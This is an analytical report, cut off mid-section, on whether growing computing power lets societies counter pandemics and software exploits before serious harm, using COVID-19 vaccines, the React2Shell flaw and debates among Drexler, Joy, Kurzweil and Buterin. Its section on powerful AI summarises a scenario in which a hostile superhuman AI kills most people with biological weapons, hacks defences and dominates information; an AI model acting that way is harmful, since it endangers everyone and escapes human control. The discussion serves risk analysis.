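# Does growing computing power make it easier to counter technological threats before they cause serious harm?

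## What counts as countering a threat in time

Some technological threats can start small and spread, such as a pathogen altered in a laboratory or an attack on software that runs on millions of machines. Defenders then have to find out what is happening, develop some protection and get it to the people or systems at risk before the damage grows too large. Computers already do parts of this work, and the world's computing power is growing quickly. Some writers conclude that societies will soon be able to counter new threats almost as fast as they appear, particularly if governments and companies mobilise. Others reply that the slow parts of the work involve little calculation, or that attackers gain as much from cheap computing as defenders do.

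The first COVID-19 vaccines show where the disagreement comes from. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus on 11 January 2020. Within two days a US government laboratory had designed a vaccine candidate, according to *Developing pandemic-busting vaccines in 100 days*, an essay by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. Moderna turned that design into a product, which US regulators authorised 342 days after the sequence was published. Pfizer and BioNTech, the fastest developers, took 326 days. Design took less than one per cent of the 342 days, so a computer that did it instantly would have brought the vaccine forward by at most two days.

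A threat is a harmful agent or capability that technology has made possible or could spread. This report includes natural epidemics because defenders go through the same steps against them. A countermeasure is anything made or done to stop or limit a particular threat, such as a vaccine, a drug or a software fix. Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation available for a task, including running AI models. The response lag is the time from the start of a threat until enough people or systems have protection to limit the harm. The 326 days cover only part of that lag. They leave out the weeks in which the virus spread before anyone had sequenced it, and they end at authorisation, when most people waiting for the vaccine had not had a dose.

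### Seven stages, for a vaccine

Detection means noticing that something new is causing harm. Its speed depends on whether clinics and laboratories look for that harm and whether governments report what is found. CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), which drew on 46 interviews, points out that many regions do not prioritize surveillance, and that a country may keep quiet for fear that others will close their borders. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects AI to flag unusual disease patterns across scattered human, animal and plant health records. AI can only analyze data that have been collected, so it will not flag a patient whom nobody tested.

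Characterisation establishes what the agent is, how it spreads and whom it hurts most. Vaccine developers need this information to decide whom to enrol in trials, and regulators need it to weigh a vaccine's benefit against its risk. Computers compare genomes and simulate epidemics quickly, but the simulations need data on who infected whom and how many died, which arrive only as fast as the outbreak produces them and people in the field record them.

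Design is the stage of vaccine development that looks most like a computing problem, and for COVID-19 most of it had been done before the virus appeared. Researchers who had worked on vaccines against SARS and MERS, two related coronaviruses, already knew how to provoke a strong immune response to the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. Design might take far longer for a virus from an unfamiliar family, and more computing power might save a lot of that time. CEPI judged in 2022 that the computational methods were relatively mature, but that gaps in the understanding of biology and immunity limited their use. AI has improved a great deal since then, but only experiments can determine whether those gaps are still as limiting.

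Testing took most of the time. A Phase III trial gives the vaccine to only some of the volunteers and compares the two groups once enough people have caught the disease. This averaged 16 weeks for the COVID-19 vaccines in CEPI's analysis. Part of that time is spent waiting between doses and for immunity to develop. The analysis assumes two doses 28 days apart, and a full immune response traditionally takes 14 to 21 days to observe. Computers helped with smaller parts of the work. Pfizer used automated data cleaning to close its trial database within 22 hours of the last entries, which typically takes three to six weeks, and AstraZeneca used epidemic forecasts to choose countries where cases would accumulate. Better predictions of which candidate will work might also save some of the 13 weeks that Pfizer and BioNTech spent comparing several candidates and doses in people.

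A more ambitious approach is to authorise a vaccine based on an early marker in the blood that predicts protection, instead of waiting for infections. CEPI relies on something like this for its target of a vaccine in 100 days, which allows about eight weeks for testing. Computation could help find such markers, but researchers would still have to validate them in people before the outbreak.

Companies can make small batches of a vaccine faster than they can supply whole populations. BioNTech could make its first experimental batches within a week, on equipment it had built for cancer treatments. Supplying whole populations takes factories, raw materials, trained staff and vials. Software can plan a production run, but it can't provide these. Companies shortened this stage mainly by taking financial risks. AstraZeneca, for example, signed manufacturing agreements in April 2020 and began commercial-scale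 production in early summer, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

Distribution moves the product to where people need it. COVAX, a partnership that bought and shipped vaccines for poorer countries, had delivered more than 1.84 billion doses by the time of CEPI's 2022 study, but it lacked money early on and ran into export bans. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* attributes the unequal access of those years to short supply, so some apparent distribution delays are really production delays. Better demand forecasts would help a little.

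The last stage is uptake, when people take the vaccine. Healio (2022) quoted Melanie Saville of CEPI as saying that the value of a fast vaccine depends on how long it takes to vaccinate the population "to an impactful level". Computation can help officials find people who have not come forward, but it has much less influence on whether those people decide to be vaccinated.

These stages can overlap, and overlapping them was one of the main ways developers saved time in 2020. CEPI estimates that they also cut the idle time between steps, such as handovers and committee reviews, from about 12 months to less than three weeks. Little of that gain seems to have come from computing. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one stage cannot shorten the whole process by more than that stage's share of the total time, which limits how much time faster design can save.

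### The same stages, for a software flaw

On 29 November 2025 the security researcher Lachlan Davidson told Meta about a flaw in React, a widely used library for building web pages. The flaw let an attacker run code on an affected server by sending a specially made request, without logging in. It received the maximum severity score of 10.

*React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025) gives the dates of the response to this software flaw, which went through the same stages as the response to a new virus. One person detected the flaw and reported it before any attack was publicly known, whereas a new virus is usually detected because people are already ill. Characterisation took a day, with Meta's security team verifying the report on 30 November, according to Aras in *Inside React2Shell*. The developers designed and tested a patch, which is a change to software that removes a flaw, within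 the next three days and published it on 3 December. Programmers test a patch by running the changed program, and they can do this as often as their machines allow, without needing volunteers or waiting for anyone to fall ill, so more computing power directly shortens this stage. Producing a vaccine requires factories, but a patch is a file that can be copied and distributed by download.

The two cases look alike again in uptake. Every organisation that ran the affected code had to find out that it did and then install the new version. The Bangladeshi government's response team, BGD e-GOV CIRT, told organisations in *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in React Server Components (CVE-2025-55182)* to search their projects and stored software images for the vulnerable packages, and to suspect even applications generated from standard templates. It recommended an emergency filter in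 front of the server as a stopgap. Specialists call this part of the work remediation, which means repairing a known weakness in the systems that have it, as distinct from writing the repair. Known flaws that still await a fix form a backlog.

Operators had very little time to respond. Davidson reports that a working exploit, or way to attack through the flaw, was circulating about 30 hours after the disclosure. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) records that on 5 December, two days after the patch, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use.

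In a case like this, it is unclear when the response lag starts. The patch was 30 hours early if measured from when the exploit appeared, but late if measured from when the faulty code first went out to users, though nobody may have been harmed in between. The first infection is a natural starting point for an epidemic, but for software the choice of starting point can decide whether a response looks fast or slow. Published figures are comparable only if they are measured from the same starting point.

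### Three meanings of "in time"

The strictest test is whether protection arrives before any harm begins. COVID-19 vaccines failed this test, since 1.6 million people had died by the day of the first authorisation that CEPI counts. A vaccine in 100 days would also have failed, because about 200,000 people had died by then, according to Saville.

A second test is whether protection arrives before the harm peaks, while most of it can still be avoided. Saville's comparison is about this test, but a vaccine that regulators authorise on day 100 does little until enough people have had it. The test is harder to meet when a threat has a short doubling time, which is the time it takes for the number of people affected to double. If that is a week, a delay of ten weeks multiplies the number about a thousandfold. Measures such as contact tracing and distancing allow more time by slowing the spread,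 and CEPI presents its 100-day target as a complement to them.

The third test is whether protection arrives before the harm becomes irreversible, which depends on whose harm is meant. Every death is irreversible, but a society's irreversible loss may be the chance to contain the threat. CEPI holds that by December 2020 the pandemic "had become unstoppable". On that reading, the vaccines failed the first and third tests, though they could still protect everyone the virus had not yet reached.

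For React2Shell, the result also varies, but from one operator to another. Operators who installed the patch on the first day were probably safe on all three counts. Those who installed it a few days later fixed the vulnerability but may still have had an intruder, because an attacker who had already copied passwords or access keys could go on using them. In *React2Shell CVE-2025-55182*, Smith therefore advises operators who find signs of an attack to replace every credential that the server could reach. Replacing credentials doesn't recover customer records that someone has already copied. By contrast, an attack that only knocks a service offline for a day may peak before anyone responds, but restoring a backup undoes most of the harm.

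So a claim that responses will be "fast enough" needs to specify one of these tests. A person could reasonably be optimistic about preventing irreversible harm but pessimistic about preventing the first losses.

### How fast computing power is growing

*Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. Performance per dollar is growing more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that from 2023 to 2025 a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more performance each year, with a range of 36 to 66 per cent. The estimate uses purchase prices and the performance listed on the chips' specification sheets, which can differ a good deal from performance on real workloads. Much of the growth in supply evidently comes from buyers spending more.

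The cost of getting a given result from an AI model has fallen faster than the cost of chips because models have also become more efficient. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of reaching a given score on standard tests fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year for frontier models. This is probably the most relevant of the three figures for a defender who wants to run a model on a problem, though a test score doesn't show that the model can produce a working vaccine or patch.

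A defender may still be unable to get computing power in the week of an emergency. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100, a common AI chip, on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that capacity for immediate hire had sold out. Several providers' list prices for the same chip were still rising in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. A government could reserve capacity in advance or take it over in a crisis, so even the computational part of a response depends somewhat on mobilisation.

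### Computation before and after release

Once a threat is circulating, defenders can base their calculations on the actual virus or exploit. But their time is limited, and they may lose any time they save in design while waiting for trials, factories or system administrators.

Before a threat appears, defenders have time but no definite target. Their head start is the time between learning that a threat is possible and its release. With React2Shell it was short: four days of private work before the disclosure, and 30 hours more before the exploit. With coronaviruses it was years, because of SARS and MERS. CEPI wants to create head starts deliberately. About 260 known viruses can infect humans, and they belong to roughly 25 families, so CEPI proposes a library of perhaps 100 prototype vaccines that developers could adapt when a relative of one of those viruses appears. Developers could use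 computation for much of the design work, and the slow human testing of the prototypes would happen before an outbreak, so it wouldn't add to the response lag. Many of the prototypes would never be used. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense similarly argues that AI needs datasets, test facilities and trained people in place before a crisis.

Some preparation removes the need to design a defence against each new threat. A standing defence is protection already in place that works against many threats. Examples include clean indoor air and code written in a programming language that rules out a common class of memory errors.

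Attackers can also compute in advance, and they choose when to release a threat. The Commission cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers used AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins, and most of the screening programs used by companies that sell synthetic DNA failed to recognise the sequences. The defender's position depends on the offence–defence balance, which is how much money or effort a defender needs to offset a given amount from an attacker. Cheaper computation for everyone could move that balance either way.

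## Arguments that computing favours the defender, and the replies

The idea that computing will help defenders is older than modern AI. Its early advocates developed it for a technology that still doesn't exist, and the objections they faced apply equally to pathogens.

### Designing the defence in advance

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler expected that people would one day build "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that could put together almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. A dangerous one that escaped could multiply like a germ. To prepare, Drexler proposed "design-ahead", which means using known physics to design a machine before anyone has the tools to make it. He thought computers would take over much of this work, because automated engineering systems would eventually design things more reliably than any group of human engineers.

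He envisioned an "active shield", a population of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. Engineers, hobbyists and automated systems would develop it by playing both sides of an arms race inside sealed laboratories. Each laboratory would have a work space no wider than a human hair and a charge that would incinerate the contents if anyone broke in.

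Drexler argued that such a shield is physically possible, that computers can help design it early, and that contests in sealed laboratories can show whether it works. He did not go so far as to say that defenders could have it ready in time. Assemblers have to build the shield, so nobody can make it until dangerous replicators are possible too. Designing it ahead would remove the design stage from the response lag, but defenders would still have to produce it. He also conceded that a dangerous replicator is far simpler to design than a system that can stop it, "just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system".

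Drexler therefore relied on delay. Whoever developed assemblers first would keep them isolated, give the public only versions that made approved products, and destroy the records of how the first ones were made. He admitted that this would not stop independent development forever. The plan also works only if the first developer is well-meaning and well ahead of its imitators.

Others doubted that active shields would be fully reliable. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, asked on a mailing list whether they were feasible. The researcher Anders Sandberg replied that natural immune systems do a fairly good job but use a lot of energy, and that he expected shields to be feasible but imperfect. Even a small failure rate could be serious if one surviving replicator can start the spread again.

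### Joy's relinquishment and Kurzweil's answer

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was much more pessimistic in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He argued that engineered organisms, nanotechnology and robots could all copy themselves, and that making them would take knowledge rather than rare materials or large factories. He doubted that anyone could build shields against them in time, and feared that an active shield might attack the living things around it, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He called for relinquishment, meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and give up some lines of research.

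The inventor Ray Kurzweil took the danger seriously and wanted faster defences against it. In *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, he agreed that a nanotechnology immune system would have to be a standing defence, in place before the threat became possible. For pathogens, he put more weight on responding quickly.

His premise was that biology is becoming an information technology. In Scientific American's *Reprogramming Biology*, he compared genes to software that people were learning to rewrite, and claimed that information technologies double their capacity and price performance in less than a year. At that rate, capability grows a thousandfold in under a decade. The article is about living longer, but he made the same comparison when he wrote about bioterrorism. His most striking evidence was that sequencing HIV took 15 years and sequencing the SARS virus took only 31 days.

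Kurzweil gave no source for either figure, and the first is wrong if it means the time from finding the virus to sequencing its genome. French researchers isolated HIV in 1983, and several groups published complete sequences in early 1985. The 31 days match the time between the World Health Organization's global alert about SARS on 12 March 2003 and the first public genome, which a Canadian laboratory posted on 12 April. But SARS had been spreading in southern China since November 2002, so the figure leaves out about four months. The real improvement was from roughly two years to about a month, which is still impressive but much smaller than he claimed.

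Sequencing is also part of characterisation, and its speed is a poor guide to how quickly the later stages will go. Effective drug combinations for HIV arrived only in the mid-1990s, and there is still no licensed vaccine four decades after the virus was sequenced. Health workers stopped SARS by July 2003 using isolation and contact tracing, without a vaccine. A fast sequence does help people make diagnostic tests and start on a vaccine, as it did for COVID-19 in January 2020.

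Kurzweil's own article includes an example of this problem, torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug that raises "good" cholesterol by blocking an enzyme. He praised the drug and noted that Pfizer was spending a record $1 billion on its final trials. Pfizer stopped those trials in December 2006 because more people had died on the drug than in the comparison group. The drug had raised "good" cholesterol as intended, and only a large trial in people, which a faster computer would not have shortened much, showed that it was dangerous.

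Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), explains more generally why faster calculation doesn't speed everything else up. He expects computing itself to improve enormously. Even when he assumed that growth must eventually level off, his median estimate was a further improvement of about 20 orders of magnitude in operations per second per dollar. Communication is different, because signals already travel at close to the speed of light. So is physical action. If a controller sends a command across a device of size *L* at signal speed *v*, and the device's own sluggishness adds a delay of *K* for each unit of size, the controller waits about (2/*v* + *K*)*L* seconds for the result. The speed of the processor makes no difference to that wait. (Sandberg gives the wait in processor cycles, and his printed formula divides by the processor's frequency where it should multiply.)

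Decisions are similarly limited by how soon information arrives, because someone who acts before then is guessing. Human oversight adds another limit, because people need time to deliberate. Sandberg's example is a nuclear missile, which takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington but only five between Islamabad and Delhi. Faster computers don't give leaders in Islamabad or Delhi more time to deliberate.

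He also describes cases in which speed makes a sudden difference. Japan's earthquake warning system can stop trains before the shaking reaches them, and an airbag controller decides within 15 to 30 milliseconds of a crash whether to fire the airbag. In both cases, the slow work of preparing the response was already done, and the calculation only had to trigger it. Sandberg likewise thinks that in fast-moving events people may have time only for actions they planned beforehand. Computing should therefore help a defender most when stocks, equipment and authority to act already exist.

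### The comparison with computer viruses

Kurzweil's other argument was based on computer viruses, which copy themselves as pathogens do. Their writers have the same tools as the defenders, but Kurzweil (2006) pointed out that the viruses had not shut down the internet. He credited an evolving "immune system" of programmers and security companies that answered new viruses within hours or days. He thought it worked well partly because the programmers did not need licences and their products did not need certification. Viruses still caused billions of dollars of damage, but he estimated the network's benefits at hundreds of times that amount.

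In an essay for Edge, an online science magazine, he applied this to biology. Scientists who develop defences need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which takes years, while bioterrorists don't. He concluded that biological defence needs to innovate as fast as software does, and that the public should tolerate more risk to achieve this.

Kurzweil is right that the rules apply to medicine and not to software, but regulation doesn't explain the whole difference between the two fields. Programmers can withdraw a faulty patch, but vaccine developers can't remove a dose once it has been injected. Lighter regulation would shorten the queues and reduce the paperwork, but people would still have to wait for immunity to develop, and a promising drug could still prove harmful in trials, as torcetrapib did.

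Kurzweil's account of software also leaves out how long a fix can take to reach the systems that need it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that software in power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure can go without patches for years or even decades. Operators may be unable to interrupt the service, the developer may have gone out of business, or other equipment may work only with the old version. They make an exception for programs that update often, such as Chrome. Kurzweil's comparison with an immune system therefore fits Chrome much better than it fits the software in a water plant. More computing power doesn't obviously help the plant, unless it lets someone find a way to protect the old system without stopping it.

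The internet may also have survived partly because most criminals want money, and a ransom is hard to collect from someone whose network no longer works. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, observes that cyberterrorists, who do want destruction, have so far been fairly unsophisticated. If AI made them as capable as a skilled criminal group, the internet's survival to date would be weaker evidence that it will withstand future attacks.

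Lohn's survey is the broadest attempt to work out whether AI will help attackers or defenders in cyber conflict. He collected nine arguments from the literature for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, added 48 claims about the general character of cyber conflict, and considered how each might change as AI improves. He identified 44 likely effects and concluded that some favour attackers, some favour defenders, and no single answer covers the field. He acknowledges that these are preliminary judgements rather than measurements.

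Two arguments on his lists, that attackers need only one success and that they must penetrate every defence, can both be true although they look contradictory. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each of three independent layers of protection, one attempt in a thousand succeeds on average. But an attacker who tries 1,000 organisations with the same protection has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one break-in. If AI raises the chance for each layer to one in five, the risk to each organisation rises eightfold and a break-in somewhere becomes almost certain. Adding two more layers would bring the risk below where it started, but only if the layers are independent. Drexler had made the same point about engineering in general, warning that a dozen redundant parts do no good if they share a fatal design error.

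Other items on the lists have little to do with computing. Lohn includes defenders' greater bureaucracy and the need for defensive systems to stay reliable. A hospital can't let an AI system reconfigure its network overnight if a mistake might turn off the ventilators, whereas an attacker can usually try again. Much also depends on the defender. Unlike a small company, a large bank can pay for specialists to watch its network around the clock. Cheap AI might therefore help the small company more, provided someone there has time to act on the results.

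Joy and Kurzweil eventually found some common ground. *A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005) criticised the decision to publish the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which US government and university scientists had reconstructed. They called for international agreements to limit such publications, which is a narrow form of relinquishment, and for a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against new viruses, natural or man-made. Money and urgency may achieve less in such a programme than they did in the wartime project, which had one goal and could test its product within weeks of having enough material. A defence programme has to prepare for many viruses and test its products in people. Kurzweil and Joy suggested RNA interference, a way of switching genes off, as a promising tool. The quickest vaccines of 2020 used messenger RNA instead, which is a reason for such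 a programme to back several methods at once.

### Making defence grow as fast as AI

Red Queen Bio, which the biotechnology firm HelixNano spun out with $15 million in funding led by OpenAI, has proposed a more recent version that it calls "defensive co-scaling". The company claims that biological risk grows exponentially with the abilities of AI. Traditional biodefence has flat budgets and assumes fairly static threats, and governments can't increase their spending exponentially. The company concludes that defence will fall behind unless its abilities and funding are tied to the forces driving AI.

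Red Queen Bio plans to work with leading AI companies to map possible threats and prepare medical countermeasures in advance, using the newest models and automated laboratories. Each better model should then strengthen the defence as well as the threat. The company also wants market incentives modelled partly on catastrophe insurance. It reasons that investors with trillions of dollars in AI will not accept an uninsured risk on the scale of COVID-19.

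The technical half of the plan is plausible for designing countermeasures, but better models would do little to shorten human trials. The plan therefore depends more on preparing countermeasures before a threat appears than on growth in computing. The financial half seems to me weaker as a forecast than as a proposal. An AI company would bear only a small part of the cost of a pandemic, so it has less reason to pay for prevention than the world as a whole. Governments could change that by requiring insurance or setting a levy, and Red Queen Bio says it is talking to policymakers. For now, $15 million is very small compared with the spending it is supposed to keep up with.

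The plan also carries some risk, because mapping threats to counter them may produce knowledge that helps attackers. The launch set off an argument online about whether the company had explained its work and its security well enough. The company's supporters answered that defence has to start somewhere, and that harsh public criticism discourages the people who try.

An attacker could also respond to any plan of this kind by switching agents. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme before he defected, pointed out in his memoir *Biohazard* that an enemy who knows which vaccine troops have received can use a different agent. An attacker might also modify the original agent to get around the countermeasure, or become interested in an agent because defenders are studying it. Cheap computing could make such changes easier to plan.

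Research on countermeasures can leave defenders worse off. Suppose that in an emergency, defenders could quickly counter nine of ten possible attacks but not the tenth. An attacker who doesn't know which attack they can't counter has a one in ten chance of picking it. If defenders study all ten and publish the results, the attacker will pick that one every time.

This example assumes an attacker who reads the results, can switch freely and wants the most damage. Real programmes are less flexible. Soviet weapons scientists often seem to have specialised in a single microbe, so they had more reason to modify it than to switch to another. Effective countermeasures against several agents may also make a whole weapons programme less attractive. Defenders should still prefer measures that work against many threats, such as clean air and protective equipment, and be careful about publishing which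 threats they can't counter. CEPI's proposed library of prototype vaccines would be less broad, covering whole families of viruses but not agents outside them.

Concern about attackers also shapes the recommendations the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made in July 2026, when it added AI as the sixteenth technology priority in its programme. The Commission wants the United States to fund AI-based surveillance and forecasting, and AI help with diagnostics and the discovery of countermeasures, all of which would speed up a response. Its other recommendations would mostly help prevent or trace attacks. They include tools to tell natural genetic sequences from designed ones, watermarks for the output of biological design systems, secure facilities for testing AI models before release, and closer screening by companies that make DNA.

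The Commission evidently doesn't expect faster responses to be enough. It cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds produced much stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had access to a leading AI model. Turning such a plan into a weapon would still take much more work. The Commission also acknowledges that users can modify openly released models and run them without any company's oversight, and that no single measure will close all the gaps.

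### When both sides have powerful AI

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes the most optimistic version of the argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is a scenario in which a superhuman AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the attacker extraordinary new powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly where they are today. He argues that if AI can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, as it can in the scenario, defenders should also have far better technology, which makes a quick and complete victory for the attacker unlikely.

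He estimates that better ventilation, filtering and ultraviolet light might cut transmission of airborne diseases fourfold. Constant testing, so that infected people know at once to stay at home, might cut it threefold, and generally strengthening people's immune systems might cut it 1.5-fold. Together, these would reduce R0, the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune, 18-fold. He gives a range of 10- to 20-fold for the overall reduction and says this would stop even measles. Estimates of R0 for measles usually run from 12 to 18, so the upper part of his range would stop it, but the lower part might not.

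The result depends heavily on how many people have the protection. If each of the three measures reached only half of the situations in which people infect each other, the reductions would fall to factors of 1.6, 1.5 and 1.2, which together cut transmission by a factor of a little under three. A disease with an R0 of 15 would still have one of about five. The filters and lamps already exist, so the main limit on this defence is the work of buying and installing them. Buterin answers that if the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit lamps and sensors in buildings. That is a fair criticism of the scenario, but it is less reassuring if AI gets much better at design while construction stays slow. Buterin agrees that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy soon in today's world.

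He also states three conditions for success. Physical security must be run by many local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control. The AI must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking. And it must not dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. His argument therefore supports spreading AI abilities widely enough that no developer gets very far ahead, but it gives little reason to expect defence to succeed if one does.

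Buterin believes that software will strongly favour defence in the long run. He argues that developers will be able to run the best bug-finding systems on their own code and fix the flaws before release, so attackers with the same systems will find little. He admits that an attacker with sole access to such a system would do well in the meantime, and that he is more optimistic than most experts. Part of his evidence is a chart of falling bug rates that he had an AI research tool compile, which is weak support for such a large claim. His argument also applies only to new code, so it doesn't help with the old systems that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe unless somebody replaces them.

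Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic about biology. They argue that a pathogen copies itself while defenders are still developing a cure, which takes time however good the tools are, so much of the damage happens before the cure is ready. The biologist Kevin Esvelt makes a similar argument about the speed of spread. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that governments should restrict access to AI systems that could help make weapons of mass destruction. They add that many viruses still have no cure, but a disease can be controlled without one, as measles is by vaccination. Their argument applies most strongly to countermeasures that defenders design after a pathogen is released, and much less to clean air, which protects people from the first day.

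The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *When Technology Overtakes Security* (2013) that attackers usually get new tools first, because they are more nimble than institutions such as police forces, they ignore laws and procedures, and destroying something is easier than protecting it. This pattern is common, but React2Shell was a partial exception, because the developers learned of the flaw privately and patched it first. Defenders can arrange to be first when they control access to a discovery or tool, but they can't easily get everyone to install the resulting fix.

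Schneier's larger worry is that as destructive technology becomes cheaper, more people will be able to use it, and eventually one person acting alone could cause a catastrophe. If each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing one in a given year, the world should expect about eight a year. This calculation assumes that everyone has the means, which restrictions on materials and AI models are meant to prevent. Schneier doubts that such restrictions can hold forever. He recommends resilience, meaning systems that survive an attack, though he thinks it mainly gives society more time.

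### Has the balance shifted before?

Schneier grants that society has won so far, and some writers expect it to keep winning. They argue that the offence–defence balance has barely changed through several technological revolutions. The cost of computing has fallen by about seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither taken over the internet nor disappeared. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about six orders of magnitude, with no visible rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's population killed in war each year has varied widely since 1400 but shows almost no long-run trend. One proposed explanation is that attackers usually have to defend themselves too. An invading army has to hold the territory it takes, and a hacker has to guard against other hackers, so a new tool tends to help each side both attack and defend.

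The record is a good reason to distrust predictions of sudden collapse, but it measures outcomes, which can stay steady while the balance between attack and defence changes. Machine guns helped defenders but still raised the death toll, because generals kept ordering attacks. Nuclear weapons moved the balance a long way towards attack. The United States spent heavily on a missile shield during the Cold War but never got one that worked. Deterrence and the difficulty of making the bombs have probably done more than any defence to prevent their use.

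The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 per cent a year from 1980 to 2020, faster than the economy. Some of that growth reflects how much more there is to protect. But if defenders have had to keep spending more to hold losses steady, the balance may have been shifting towards attackers throughout that time. Lohn warns that such comparisons are hard because published estimates of what an attack costs differ by as much as six orders of magnitude.

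Biological attacks have been so rare that we can learn little from the lack of a trend. Few people have wanted to carry one out, and those who did needed laboratory skills that cheap sequencing doesn't provide. The explanation that attackers are also defenders also fits biological attackers badly, because a small group willing to die has nothing to defend afterwards. A stable balance would disappoint optimists too. If a ten-million-fold fall in the cost of computing has left hackers and their targets roughly where they were, defenders have no obvious reason to expect the next fall to put them ahead.

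## Models of the race between spread and response

The history of attack and defence provides little evidence about how much a faster response would help. Simple models can estimate the benefit if their assumptions roughly fit the threat.

### What a day of delay costs

Suppose a threat doubles every *d* days and defenders stop it completely after *T* days. By then it has affected 2^(*T*/*d*) times as many people or machines as at the start. If *d* is three days, responding ten days sooner cuts the number of cases by a factor of 2^(10/3), or about ten. Those ten days can be saved at any stage of the response, so detecting an outbreak ten days sooner helps at least as much as designing a vaccine ten days sooner.

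Saving ten days matters more when a threat spreads faster. The Japan Times (2021) reported in December that cases of Omicron, then a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, were doubling roughly every two days in Denmark. At that rate, cases grow 32-fold in ten days, compared with less than threefold for a disease whose cases double every week.

The formula works only while the threat has plenty of targets left. To show what happens later, the table uses a hypothetical disease that starts with one case in a population of 10 million. Cases double every three days at first, then grow more slowly as fewer people remain to infect. If nobody intervenes, everyone eventually catches it. The table shows how many people the disease infects before a response on a given day, and how many it infects if the response comes ten days earlier.

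| Day of response | Infected by then | Infected if ten days earlier | Share of infections avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10,300 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 75 | 7.7 million | 2.5 million | 68% |
| 100 | 9.99 million | 9.91 million | 0.8% |

Responding ten days sooner reduces infections by the largest percentage early in the wave, but it prevents the most infections in the middle, more than five million. By day 100 the wave has passed, and responding ten days sooner makes almost no difference. Defenders who are very late may therefore need to respond several weeks sooner to see much benefit.

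All this assumes that the countermeasure protects everyone at once, but a vaccination campaign takes months. It also assumes a single wave and an unchanging population. COVID-19 came in several waves, partly because new variants appeared and immunity faded, so a vaccine that came too late for one wave could still help with the next.

The number of initial cases and the doubling time *d* matter as much as the response lag. If *d* is three days, an attacker who infects 16 people instead of one gains four doublings, which leaves defenders 12 fewer days. People can lengthen *d* by avoiding each other. Over a lag of 60 days, a threat that doubles every three days grows about a millionfold, and one that doubles every six days grows about a thousandfold. Slowing the spread by half in this case reduces growth as much as cutting the lag from 60 days to 30.

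### How much time faster computing can save

Amdahl's law can be written as a formula. If one part of a process takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

For a COVID-19 vaccine whose design took 2 of about 340 days, design's share of the total time, *p*, is roughly 0.006. Making design ten times faster gives an overall speedup, S, of 1.005, and making it instant gives 1.006. Either way, about 338 days remain. Halving a 16-week Phase III trial would save 56 days and give an S of about 1.2.

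This calculation leaves out the earlier coronavirus research behind the two-day design. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) states that developers can now design such a vaccine within 24 hours of sequencing a pathogen, but the study it cites for this credits similar preparation. If a vaccine for a virus from an unfamiliar family took a year to design, and the other stages still took 338 days, design would take up 52 per cent of the total time. Designing the vaccine instantly would then make the whole response about twice as fast.

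Computing may also shorten testing by reducing the number of trials needed. If each vaccine candidate has a 50 per cent chance of passing a 16-week trial, and developers test one at a time, they will need 32 weeks of trials on average. If better predictions raised that chance to 80 per cent, the average would fall to 20 weeks. Computing could save time in production too, for example by finding a process with fewer steps. The *p* in Amdahl's law should therefore include all the work that computing speeds up, and that total is harder to estimate than the time spent on design.

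The law also assumes that the stages happen one after another. When they overlap, as they did in 2020, speeding up a stage saves time only if other work was waiting for it. Each stage's share of the total time also changes as the other stages get faster. Two days of design would be 2 per cent of a 100-day response, so faster design becomes somewhat more valuable as trials and manufacturing speed up.

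### A vaccine in 100 days

The most detailed estimate of what a faster response could achieve comes from Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*. They fitted an epidemic model to estimated excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China, then reran it with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 100 days after scientists published the genome. In this scenario, each country began vaccinating 232 days earlier than it really did and continued at its historical pace.

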